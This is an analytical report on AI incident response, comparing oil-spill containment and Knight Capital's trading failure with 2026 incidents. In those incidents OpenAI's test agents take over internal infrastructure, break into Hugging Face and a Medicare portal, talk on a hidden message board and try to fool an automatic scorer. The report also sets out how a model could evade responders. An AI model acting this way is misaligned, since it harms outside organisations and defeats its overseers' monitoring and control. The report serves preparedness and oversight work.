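In July 2010 ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell announced that they would spend $1 billion on a shared system for containing deepwater blowouts. They founded the Marine Well Containment Company to run it. The first version, ready early in 2011, included a capping stack and equipment for collecting up to 60,000 barrels a day, about the flow of BP's well. A group of smaller companies built a cheaper system around ships that already worked in the Gulf. Another industry body keeps capping stacks in Norway, Brazil, South Africa and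 Singapore. US nuclear plants have a similar arrangement, sharing two warehouses of pumps and generators.

The industry had a strong reason to pay for this, because the government now wouldn't let a company drill a new deepwater well until it had shown that it could get containment equipment. The first new permit after the accident went to a company that had signed up with the smaller group, in February 2011. The spill eventually cost BP about $65 billion, 65 times what the four companies had promised to spend.

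Regulators then wanted to see the equipment work. In July 2012 the Marine Well Containment Company shipped its capping stack, which weighs about 100 tons, into the Gulf, lowered it through nearly 7,000 feet of water, locked it onto a dummy wellhead and put it under pressure to check the seal. The group of smaller companies passed a similar test in 2013. These tests show that the ships, cranes, robots and crews can get a stack into place, and BP had none of that ready in April 2010. They can't show that the stack would work in a real blowout, because a dummy wellhead doesn't blast out oil and gas.

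For an AI developer, the equivalent of a capping stack is a set of tools for recognising a particular model's activity on other people's machines, together with signed agreements with cloud companies to search for copies and stop them. A developer that starts negotiating these agreements after a model has escaped will lose days to legal work. Developers could buy much of this jointly, since nearly all would need the same things in an emergency but few will ever have to use them. Membership of the group would have to be open to small developers at a fair price, because they have the fewest staff and would otherwise also have the least equipment.

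The group could test its system as the oil companies did. A cloud company could hide 20 copies of a harmless program on rented machines in several countries and give the responders only a description of how the program behaves. The responders would have to find and stop every copy, and the test would measure how long they took to stop the first and last copies and how many they missed. Even if they found all 20, their true miss rate could be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence), and a harmless program doesn't try to hide, as a dangerous model might. But the first such test would probably reveal basic failures, such as a cloud company whose night staff have never heard of the agreement.

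### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Oil companies had weeks to improvise, but Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, had less than an hour on 1 August 2012. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, describes what happened. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

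Knight used a program called a router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the exchanges. An old function in the router kept sending small orders until a counter showed that it had filled the customer's order. Knight stopped using this function in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 staff moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting the old function. If anything started the function after that, it would keep sending orders even after the customer's order was filled.

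In July 2012 the trading firm Knight installed new software for a New York Stock Exchange scheme. It used the same on-switch as an old function that staff meant to delete. A technician failed to install the software on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When the market opened on 1 August, customers' orders reached the eighth server and started the old function, which turned 212 orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions and lost over $460 million on them.

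From 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, one of Knight's internal systems sent staff 97 emails that named the router and described the error as "Power Peg disabled", after the old function. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

After the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but nothing stopped trading when the position exceeded it. The monitoring screen didn't show the limits or raise an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight had no procedures for a serious incident, so its technicians looked for the fault while the router went on trading. They then removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working properly. Orders arriving at those servers now started the old function too, and the losses grew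 faster.

Reverting to the previous version is a common first response to a faulty software update and the obvious response to a dangerous model. It was the wrong response at Knight because the fault was in the old software. Disconnecting the router would have worked whatever the cause, and staff could then have looked for the fault without time pressure. The SEC concluded that technicians had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

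### Ten million dollars a minute

Knight lost $460 million in 45 minutes, or about $10.2 million a minute. The table shows roughly what it would have lost if trading had stopped earlier, assuming the losses grew steadily. They probably grew faster towards the end, so stopping early would have saved more.

| How trading stops | Time after the market opens | Approximate loss |
|---|---|---|
| Automatically, once unwanted positions reach $100 million | 41 seconds | $7 million |
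| A technician notices and may disconnect the router alone | 5 minutes | $51 million |
| The technician first needs approval, which takes 15 minutes | 20 minutes | $204 million |
| As it happened | 45 minutes | $460 million |

Waiting fifteen minutes for approval, which is quick at most companies, would have cost Knight about $153 million. No executive could have learned enough in that time to make a better decision than the technician. An organisation that runs fast software therefore has to decide in advance who can stop it, and program the software to stop itself in some cases. At the average rate, Knight's unwanted positions passed the account's $2 million limit in less than a second. If that limit had been connected to the router, the incident would have ended before anyone noticed it.

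The US market access rule, which the SEC adopted in 2010, already required controls of this kind. Brokers must check orders before they reach an exchange and block any that would take a customer or the whole firm over a preset limit, that have an implausible price or size, or that appear to be duplicates. They must review their controls every year, and their chief executives must certify that the controls comply with the rule.

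Knight had reviewed its controls in 2011 and concluded that it complied. The review mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The chief executive then certified that the firm had "processes" to comply, which was not what the rule required. Knight paid $12 million to settle the first case brought under the rule (SEC, 2013). An AI developer's annual review could easily fail in the same way, by confirming that every alarm works but not considering what an agent could do without triggering one.

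The nearest equivalent for AI is a checkpoint between a developer's agents and the outside world that blocks forbidden actions instead of reporting them. It needs a limit for all agents together as well as for each one. If 1,000 agents may each contact 10 outside servers an hour, together they can contact 10,000 an hour without any of them breaking its limit. At that rate, a company-wide limit of 500 an hour would cut them off after three minutes. Setting the limit takes care because a large test might legitimately need more, and staff who have to raise it every day will eventually raise it too far.

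### Practising the shutdown

Knight's technicians made their worst mistake when they removed the new software under pressure, a procedure no one had rehearsed. A tabletop exercise might not have caught the mistake, because the participants would probably have agreed that removing the software was sensible. The technicians needed to test the removal on a copy of the system.

An AI developer should likewise stop real systems for practice. For example, once a month the person on duty could halt a training run without warning, cut one group of agents off from the network, or move a small share of customers to the previous model. Staff would then check that everything had stopped, including scheduled jobs and agents started by other agents, and restart it. Netflix has done something similar for over a decade. Its program switches off servers at random during working hours so that engineers build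 services that keep running when a server fails.

Live drills carry risks of their own. In October 2011 Knight ran a weekend test of its disaster recovery system, and on Monday one of its trading desks kept using the test data, which cost the company nearly $7.5 million. The reactor at Chernobyl exploded in 1986 during a test of its emergency power supply. A drill therefore needs a planned end, with someone responsible for removing test data and turning every safeguard back on. A developer should also run its first drills on systems that no hospital depends on.

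After its 2011 loss, Knight changed the system that had failed and added a check of test data to its disaster recovery list, but it didn't ask whether other systems could also send bad orders. The SEC criticised it for making only the changes needed to stop "the exact problem at hand" from happening again. An AI developer makes the same mistake if it finds an agent using one forbidden message board and blocks only that board.

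### How far the comparisons go

People who write about AI safety disagree about how much to borrow from older industries. Kierans and colleagues describe one group that would apply the company-wide controls of safety-critical industries to frontier AI with only minor changes. Others would choose different tools for different harms, such as some from finance and some from the containment of dangerous microbes. Kierans and colleagues lean towards the second approach, and cite Rismani and colleagues (2023), who found that hazard analysis methods from aviation and medical devices do reveal problems in machine learning systems, but that developers have to add continuous monitoring after release. Kroll and colleagues go further and reject the idea that AI is so new that safety has to be reinvented for it.

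The three accidents support Kroll and colleagues' account of how organisations fail. Whatever the technology, people can leave warnings unread, leave plans untested and examine the wrong question in reviews. The case for borrowing these industries' containment methods is weaker, because AI models differ from gas, oil and trading orders in several ways.

The oil came out of one well, and a single cap stopped it, but a model can be copied. If a model has made 100 copies of itself and responders have a 99% chance of stopping each one, they have only about a 37% chance of stopping them all (0.99 to the power 100).

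The harm from a dangerous model may also have no fixed location, which limits the comparison with chemical plants as much as the one with nuclear plants. Union Carbide could have warned the people living around its factory, but an AI developer can warn only those most likely to be affected, such as the operators of sites from which its agents download software.

The most serious difference is that a model may act against the response. It could read the responders' plans, behave well during drills, interfere with the alarms or wait until the responders had gone home. A drill with a passive stand-in for the model may therefore make the response look better than it is. Developers can partly correct for this by having skilled people play the model and try to defeat the responders, as security teams already do to simulate human attackers.

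None of these features is entirely new. In May 2017 WannaCry, a malicious program that copied itself from computer to computer, infected more than 200,000 machines in about 150 countries within a few days and forced English hospitals to cancel appointments. A security researcher stopped most of the spread by registering a web address that the program looked for before it ran, though he didn't know that this would stop it. Preparation had offered better protection than luck, because Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw two months earlier, and organisations that had installed it were largely safe. Unlike WannaCry, a capable AI agent might change its methods when people try to stop it.

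These differences are a reason for AI developers to do more emergency planning. Bhopal's doctors could examine patients in one city, and BP's engineers could try six methods on a well in a fixed place. A developer facing a model that copies itself may not get a second attempt, so it has to do in advance the work that BP did over 87 days.

The arithmetic mostly supports this reply. If better preparation raises the chance of stopping each copy from 99% to 99.9%, the chance of stopping all 100 rises from about 37% to about 90%. With 10,000 copies, the chance of stopping them all is less than 1 in 10,000 even after the improvement. By then, money spent on hunting for copies has little effect if the aim is to stop every one. A developer should therefore focus most of its effort on the first minutes, when there may be only one copy, still on the company's own machines.

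## How did AI developers respond to the incidents of 2026?

OpenAI had three chances to stop its agents before they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. It missed the first in late May, when staff saw agents using the internet without permission, and the second on 27 June, when on-call staff traced an alert to the agents and let the test continue. The third came on 5 July. A shared store that supplied software to the test machines had gone down late the day before because the agents had overloaded it. Staff trying to restore it found that someone had taken administrator control of it.

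According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, responders took the store offline that day, preserved its files and revoked the agents' credentials. They had a rebuilt version running within about six hours of opening the case, and on 6 July they reported the flaw to JFrog, the company that makes the software. This was a fast response for a security team. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents regained internet access the next day.

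OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that rebuilding the store happened to erase the message board where the agents shared their discoveries. The leaders in charge of the response didn't know the board existed, although on-call staff had traced it eight days earlier. Knowing about it would have given them a good reason to keep the tests off for longer.

### Hugging Face notices first

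From Saturday 11 July to Monday 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers and took credentials, internal data and private code. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) puts the number of agents that took part at about 700.

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion that week, before OpenAI knew about it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributes the discovery to a monitoring program that sorts security alerts with a language model and had linked several of them. Staff closed the flaw, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and reported the break-in to law enforcement. They also changed their alerts so that a serious one now reaches a responder within minutes, any day of the week.

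Hugging Face improvised part of the response. It first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions with other companies' commercial AI models. Their safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from a hacker. Staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that they could run on their own computers, and finished in hours what they said would usually take days. They advised other organisations to have such a model ready before an incident.

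AI developers could face a similar problem if they investigate an incident with their own best model, which may be the model they suspect or one closely related to it. An older model or another company's model, tested and ready for the work, would be safer.

Hugging Face didn't know whose agents had attacked it, and stated in its disclosure only that the model behind them was unknown. When it compared findings with OpenAI on 20 July, Hugging Face reported that it had found the network name of OpenAI's software store during its investigation. If Hugging Face's staff had already found the name when OpenAI first contacted them on 17 July, and had mentioned it, the companies might have made the connection three days sooner.

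### Five and a half hours

OpenAI's response began with an alert at 12:03 p.m. UTC on Sunday 19 July. The alert was about the agents taking over part of OpenAI's research infrastructure, and at first nobody linked it to Hugging Face.

| Time on 19 July (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 p.m. | A monitoring tool reports unusual activity by internal research accounts |
| 2:43 p.m. | Agents have read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself |
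| 4:48 p.m. | An agent creates a new administrator account |
| 5:37 p.m. | Responders begin stopping the hacking tests |

The first stop came 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert. If someone had answered the alert at once and applied OpenAI's current 30-minute limit for ruling out a severe alert, the tests would have stopped by about 12:35, two hours before the agents read the secrets. However, the alert would also have had to count as severe, and at first staff could see only some odd requests from internal accounts.

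The work sped up in the first hours of 20 July, when responders removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and disabled 311 folders of the software store the agents had used for messages. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible only when it asked Hugging Face to cancel credentials that Hugging Face had already revoked. OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day and the public the next day.

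Containing the model itself took much longer. On 20 July OpenAI blocked the hacking test and initially cut all outgoing network access for the agents' machines. By 23 July staff had reported that every job using that family of models was shut down and the weights were locked away. On 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the model at the centre of the attack, and of models derived from it. On 29 July, ten days after the alert, staff found one more saved version still in use and shut it down.

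The report of 23 July was therefore wrong, presumably because OpenAI had no complete list of where its models were running. The leftover version had little traffic and isn't known to have done any harm. But a single overlooked copy could matter a great deal if the model were trying to avoid shutdown.

OpenAI seems to have improvised other parts of its response as well. It already had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, but according to the technical report, agents' behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, so responding to it may take several specialist teams. The company began to define who may pause a run, isolate a system, notify victims or approve a restart only after the attack. It also began building a tool that can halt tests across the whole company by type of job, agent or task. In July, responders apparently had to find the jobs and work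 out who could make these decisions during the response itself.

### What OpenAI told the public

OpenAI disclosed its role quickly, within a day of discovering it, but later accounts contradicted parts of its first statement. In that statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the more capable of the two models involved as "pre-release". A week later the company said the model was an internal prototype that it had never intended to release. OpenAI also said in the first statement that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to get the answers to their test. Wijk and colleagues later found that the agents had quickly worked out how to produce the answers, and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

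These errors did little harm, since Hugging Face didn't need to know the agents' motives to expel them. Still, the errors are a reason to leave motives out of a first warning.

The statement also said that OpenAI's security team had discovered the activity internally. The alert on 19 July was internal, but by then Hugging Face had already contained and announced the attack. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, stresses that OpenAI didn't know about the breach until a week after it happened.

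The incident also affected outside organisations other than Hugging Face. On 28 July OpenAI said that its agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more during other tests. It was still notifying the services. Some may therefore have gone more than two weeks without a warning, during which account owners could have protected their accounts by changing their passwords.

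On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page technical report. METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a separate review the same day. Two METR staff members and Redwood's chief scientist had spent six unpaid days at OpenAI's offices and read more than a thousand transcripts of the agents' work. OpenAI could redact non-public information. The reviewers wrote that, except where noted, it had removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

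Their review covered how the agents behaved but not OpenAI's response, including its investigation and planned repairs. The reviewers didn't see OpenAI's report before publication. CrowdStrike, a security firm, helped validate OpenAI's findings, but it was working for the company and its lawyers. Almost everything public about the response therefore comes from OpenAI. The timeline is probably accurate where it overlaps with Hugging Face's records, but nobody outside OpenAI has published a check of the parts that happened entirely within the company, such as the decision of 27 June.

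*OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), by the security advisory firm IANS, concludes that OpenAI missed warning signs despite evidence of suspicious behaviour. OpenAI mostly agrees. Its technical report concedes that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and its blog post of the same day says they "should have".

### Would the new monitoring have worked?

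The most important change OpenAI made after the attack was to extend its monitoring of models' reasoning. These models write out a chain of thought before they act, and a second program can read it for signs of cheating or hacking. OpenAI was already monitoring many of its training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents this way, but not the hacking tests, even though they ran without the usual safeguards and were an obvious place to expect trouble.

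OpenAI now requires this monitoring whenever a model can use tools during training or testing and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The company says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

This claim should be discounted somewhat, for two reasons. First, OpenAI improved the monitors after the incident, specifically to catch the kind of behaviour seen in July, so it's no surprise that they catch it, and the next incident may look different. Second, even a day's warning helps little if the person on duty decides that the test can go on. The alert on 27 June, two weeks before the attack, didn't lead to action.

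The new rules for responders are meant to address this second problem. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and that person is allowed to end the experiment. OpenAI is also working on systems that stop a test if nobody answers, and it hopes eventually to make shutdown automatic in severe cases. As of August, some of these measures were still only planned.

### Pausing the training

On 18 August, OpenAI also announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models that it meant to release, and it moved staff to security and safety work. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. The company was responding both to the attack and to concerns about the hacking ability of its next model, Astra.

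The two-week pause had a fixed end, but OpenAI made the start of the larger run depend on the results of training and testing smaller models. In its statement of 26 August, the company didn't specify any test that those models had to pass. When it let the run start two days later, outsiders couldn't judge whether the new evidence was good enough or the company had waited as long as it was willing to.

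OpenAI said the pause required engineering work and delayed research. It also gave the company time to strengthen its network barriers and test them by having people attack them. An incident less than a month after the restart showed that much work remained.

### The September escape

On 20 September an agent in a training run reached the internet and used an outside chatbot. This was much less serious than breaking into a company, but it happened after OpenAI had strengthened its defences.

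In its complaint against OpenAI, as summarised in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, California says that the company detected the agents' behaviour within minutes, but that nothing stopped the run automatically and it continued for another two hours until human reviewers stepped in. If this is right and the alert counted as severe, OpenAI took about four times as long as its own 30-minute rule allows.

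The September response was still an improvement on July, when OpenAI took eight days from the start of the attack on Hugging Face to notice anything, and another five and a half hours to begin stopping the tests. Detection had apparently become quick, and most of the remaining delay came from people deciding what to do. An automatic pause would have removed most of that delay.

OpenAI then paused more than the one run, halting training and testing of its most capable models, and their use with tools, for 11 days. Such a broad response to a conversation with a chatbot makes sense if other runs relied on the same network restrictions. The company took this sign of weak containment in September more seriously than the one in June, which it had treated as a nuisance.

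The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards. This condition is looser than it sounds because OpenAI alone decided when it was met. OpenAI published its guidelines on safety cases during the pause and had announced its safety reviews by mid-November. The guidelines and reviews are better grounds for a restart than the passage of time, but they came too late to serve as published conditions for ending most of the earlier pauses.

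### The Medicare portal

On 18 June, more than three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, the US government's health insurance programme for older people. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the agent gained access. A hearing followed in October.

The delay had two parts that need different remedies. For the first 44 to 74 days, depending on when in August OpenAI found out, the company didn't know about the access. Better monitoring could have shortened that period. For the other 10 to 40 days, OpenAI knew but the government didn't. A warning that lawyers had approved in advance might have helped then, but better monitoring would not have. OpenAI was evidently able to move quickly, since in the Hugging Face case it told the victim on the day it made the connection.

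Government officials can't check for misuse or warn patients until they hear that a company's agent has been in a health system, and they may hold the records that would settle what happened. A company may want to be sure of the facts before it tells them, but the first notice could have been one paragraph long.

The dates below are for OpenAI's four main cases. "Unknown" means that the date isn't established.

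| | Takeover of the software store | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | September escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Began | 26 June | 11 July | 18 June | 20 September |
| First noticed by | OpenAI's security tool, 27 June | Hugging Face, by 16 July | OpenAI, in August | OpenAI, within minutes (alleged) |
| OpenAI linked it to its agents | 27 June | 20 July | August | 20 September |
| OpenAI began containment | 5 July | 19 July | Unknown | About two hours later (alleged) |
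| Those affected told | 6 July (JFrog) | 20 July | 10 September | Unknown |
| Made public | 5 August, in part | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | By October | By 25 September |
| From start to notice | 10 days | 9 days | 84 days | Unknown |

The starting dates involve some judgement. The nine-day delay for Hugging Face starts on 11 July, when the agents first got secret data out of its servers. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of the attacker's actions, the earliest from 9 July, and counting from then would make the delay 11 days. For the software store, the count starts on 27 June, when staff connected suspicious activity to the agents, but they didn't discover that the agents had administrator control until 5 July.

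All of these delays were longer than the half-hour limit that US nuclear plants work to. Even in the two cases that OpenAI's own monitoring detected within a day, people outside the company could have heard much sooner if the staff on duty had been required to tell them.

### One contractor, several developers

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's first disclosure, Anthropic announced that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during misconfigured tests. The Turkish news agency Anadolu reported that these tests dated back to April, so at least three months passed between the first test and the announcement. Meta and Google later disclosed incidents at the same testing contractor.

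According to NPR, Anthropic and Meta said they had found the intrusions themselves. The timing suggests that OpenAI's disclosure prompted other developers to search their records. If so, publishing it early did more good than its technical details did, and earlier private warnings between companies might have had the same effect.

Emergency response is harder when a contractor runs the tests, because the developer's monitoring may not cover the contractor's machines, and the contractor's staff may not know what the model can do or have the authority to stop it. The contract should therefore specify who watches the agents and who may halt them, and require the contractor to give the developer the logs immediately. It should also require the contractor to tell all its clients when it finds a mistake in its setup. Otherwise, one configuration error can cause the same incident at several developers,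 each of which thinks its case is isolated.

Anthropic halted its external hacking evaluations and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks, as it explained in a post of 31 August. This was sensible while the tests themselves were causing harm, but the halt in testing couldn't last, because a developer that doesn't test its models for hacking ability soon loses track of how dangerous they are. OpenAI had the same difficulty with the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face. For both companies, finding a safer place to run the tests was more important than reducing their number.

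### Bad luck or bad preparation?

OpenAI attributes the attack on Hugging Face to what the technical report calls "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". The hacking test contained 898 tasks, including 198 that OpenAI's models had never solved, some of which may be impossible. The agents kept trying for much longer than the company's commercial products would have. Earlier training had sometimes rewarded models for cheating. Agents that were meant to work alone found one another, and some dropped their objections when others urged them on.

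Evidence supports each of these causes. For example, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among the 198 unsolved ones. OpenAI also found that agents were more than 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems during the test when they ran with the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT. So the attack isn't evidence that customers' agents are about to do the same.

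The description of the incident as "unexpected" is harder to accept. By 5 July, OpenAI's staff had seen agents exchange messages, reach the internet and take over an internal system. Nobody could have predicted that Hugging Face would be the victim, but OpenAI had enough information to expect that agents in the next hacking test would try to get out. That information was spread among several teams, which was a failure of the response rather than bad luck.

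Forlini also criticizes the monitoring for failing to warn even the researchers running the test. She notes that OpenAI's report leaves out the exact instructions it gave the agents. Without them, outsiders can't tell how much the wording contributed.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI's foundation and its main company in San Francisco Superior Court. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack on Hugging Face "the predictable result" of the company's culture. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

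IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes the state's two legal claims. The first is that OpenAI competed unfairly by misleading the public about the safety of its testing and letting agents into other people's systems. The second is that its testing is a public nuisance, a term California law applies to conduct affecting a community or a considerable number of people. The examples include a software repository, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, and Australian government websites, from which agents allegedly took non-public data in June.

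The state says in its complaint that, by the time of the lawsuit, OpenAI had made public only 27 of the more than 80 losses of control it had admitted to. OpenAI reported these incidents itself, but they aren't all confirmed attacks, and many may have been minor. The company said in late July that it had found nothing else as serious as the attack on Hugging Face, but its review was still going on and the September escape hadn't happened yet.

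If the figure is right, it weakens the claim that July was a rare accident. Agents that got out of bounds 80 times would have given the company many warnings and a lot of practice in responding. How long each incident took to detect and stop also matters, because a company whose response times fell steadily over 80 small incidents would be in a much better position than one that found most of them months later in its logs. California says that OpenAI hasn't answered its detailed questions about the incidents.

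The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) quotes the complaint's allegation that the company answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages. NPR reports that the state alleges OpenAI discouraged employees from speaking up about safety. If true, this would be serious for emergency response, because employees were the first to notice the agents' behaviour in May.

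OpenAI rejects this account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, had published a detailed report and commissioned an independent one, and had notified the affected organisations.

The incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google support OpenAI's complaint that the state has singled it out over an industry-wide problem. They don't refute the more specific allegations, such as that OpenAI promised constant oversight of tests it wasn't watching closely. OpenAI has admitted that its reasoning monitors didn't cover the hacking tests, but it has also published far more about its failures than the law required. A court will have to decide whether it misled anyone. Before 20 July, though, OpenAI did not respond well, as its own timeline shows.

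The penalties would be small for OpenAI if the court counted each incident once. California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so 80 violations by two defendants would cost $400,000. Courts can count violations in other ways, which could make the total much larger. The state also wants an injunction and an order to end the alleged nuisance. These could matter more than the penalties because they might let a judge set conditions for how OpenAI tests its agents.

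Other states have made their own inquiries. Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August and that others asked it to preserve documents. A coalition of attorneys general has demanded more openness, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's announcement, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The announcement says OpenAI "released" the experimental model, but the company says it never did. The mistake matters because a law or settlement written to prevent dangerous releases wouldn't have covered this incident.

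### Who should investigate?

Lawsuits are a slow way to learn from an emergency, and they give companies reasons to disclose less. As an alternative, METR wants AI companies to track incidents systematically and have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones, according to The Decoder. The investigators would be able to run the models involved and examine the training data. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results.

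The August review was a step in this direction, and it praised OpenAI for the access it gave the reviewers. Under METR's proposal, investigators could also have tested whether the same model would attack again in a repaired environment. Such a test would have been more convincing than OpenAI's assurance that its new monitors would have caught the July attack.

METR's proposal is mostly about why agents misbehave. An investigation of the response would instead need the on-call records, the messages between teams, and interviews with the people who decided on 27 June that the test could continue. They may have had good reasons. The alert concerned a hacking test, in which suspicious activity is normal, and stopping the test might have looked like an overreaction. Until someone outside OpenAI has talked to them, it's hard to know whether the company needed better rules, better training or more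 staff on duty that Saturday.

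## How ready are developers now, and how could an outsider tell?

OpenAI already had a written incident response plan and staff on call when its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, but a developer can have both and still not be ready. Outsiders mostly have to judge readiness from documents, especially the safety frameworks in which developers say which dangerous capabilities they test for and how they respond. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had published a framework, although twenty had promised to.

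### What the frameworks promise

The table compares five developers' promises with the weaknesses that the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found in their arrangements. Some of the promises date from 2025, and the companies have since revised their frameworks.

| Developer | What it promised | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | To halt development of a model that reaches the "Critical" risk level, until it has specified adequate safeguards | Leaders can override the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the evidence |
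| Anthropic | To pause training or release if safeguards fell short, and to hold incident exercises (2025) | Version 3.0 of its policy weakened the promise to pause |
| Google DeepMind | To have internal councils approve a response plan once a model reaches an alert threshold (2025) | It is unclear which body can halt a release independently of executives |
| Meta | To address loss of control among its risks | Its thresholds are hard to measure, and nobody audits the framework |
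| xAI | To consider calling the police, blocking accounts or shutting a system down if a disaster is imminent (2025) | No procedure connects a crossed threshold to decisions about release |

Most of these promises concern slow decisions, in which a test reveals a capability and a committee discusses it. Google DeepMind's councils, listed in the forum post *All the labs AI safety plans* (2025), may be well suited to approving a plan over several days, but they can't help an engineer who finds an agent on another company's server at 3 a.m. xAI's list comes closest to a plan for such an incident, but it describes only what the company may do.

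OpenAI's promise is also weaker than it sounds. According to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), the company will "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards" that would be adequate. Taken literally, the promise would let OpenAI resume once it had written down what the safeguards must achieve, before anyone had built them.

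The promise became relevant in August 2026, when OpenAI slowed work on its next model, Astra, over its hacking ability. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* reports that OpenAI had broken up that team, called Preparedness, the month before. The article cautions that the timing doesn't prove a connection and notes that OpenAI hasn't said who made the August decision. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the framework's procedure worked or the slowdown depended on an executive whose successor might decide differently.

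### What happened to the drills?

OpenAI launched its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023, as Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023) reported. The framework included safety drills, recommended at least once a year, to give staff "muscle memory" for fast-moving emergencies. Its April 2025 replacement doesn't appear to repeat this promise. OpenAI says it still holds exercises of some kind, but without a published minimum, outsiders can't tell whether it holds enough.

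From October 2024, Anthropic promised in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, to run exercises preparing staff for pausing a training run, for an attack on the model weights, and for a severe flaw in a released model's safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's *Existential Safety Strategy* (2025) still listed "incident readiness exercises" as part of the policy's May 2025 version.

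Anthropic then rewrote the policy in February 2026. When the institute asked developers that year whether they had held a live drill, Anthropic sent links to its policy and other documents. This answer doesn't show whether the exercises continue, although a company that had held one could easily have said so.

The summer's incidents led to further changes at OpenAI. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company introduced new safety practices in August, days after Anthropic insisted that its own measures were solid enough for it not to slow down. OpenAI has announced much of its new emergency procedure, such as the 30-minute limit for ruling out a serious alert, in posts and guidelines. California can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, so these rules would be more binding if OpenAI wrote them into its framework.

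### Do the frameworks assume that prevention works?

Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that developers' safety frameworks set out tests, safeguards and conditions for release, but neglect how a developer would work with governments, cloud companies and competitors after those measures had failed. In a crisis, these groups would have their most important conversations for the first time, or without knowing how the others make decisions. One of the paper's examples is a model that gets out of its developer's control but fails to improve itself, so nobody is sure how dangerous it is.

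Mengesha argues that companies tend to prepare too little because they pay the full cost of preparing while most of the benefit goes to other people. Similarly, an executive who bears only a tenth of the harm waits too long to stop a model. Companies also have a reason to keep their plans vague, because a published trigger limits what managers can do when a competitor is catching up.

Mengesha's charge is slightly too broad. OpenAI's drills and Anthropic's exercises both prepared for cases where prevention fails, and California's SB 53 now requires frameworks to cover the response to critical safety incidents. Mengesha's point about coordination is better supported. In July 2026, OpenAI and Hugging Face were in contact for three days before they realised they were investigating the same incident.

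Mengesha accepts that prevention still deserves the most investment where human survival is at stake, but argues that some of the best uses of additional money lie outside prevention. This seems right for a developer that has spent heavily on testing and has never timed a shutdown.

### What outside assessors found

The Future of Life Institute had a panel of seven experts grade nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence available up to 3 June 2026 and a survey that five of the companies answered. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. Meta received a D+, the Chinese developer Z.ai a D-, and xAI an F. These grades are weak evidence of how ready a company is for an emergency, because the indicators cover topics as varied as watermarks and military contracts.

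A more useful survey question was which of five emergency measures each company had in place. Z.ai said it had all five, while OpenAI described its arrangements in its own words.

| Measure | Z.ai | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Return to an earlier model worldwide within 12 hours, tested in the past year | Yes | Can do so "rapidly", and did in 2025 |
| Restrict a model's abilities worldwide, tested in the past year | Yes | Can do so; gives no date for a test |
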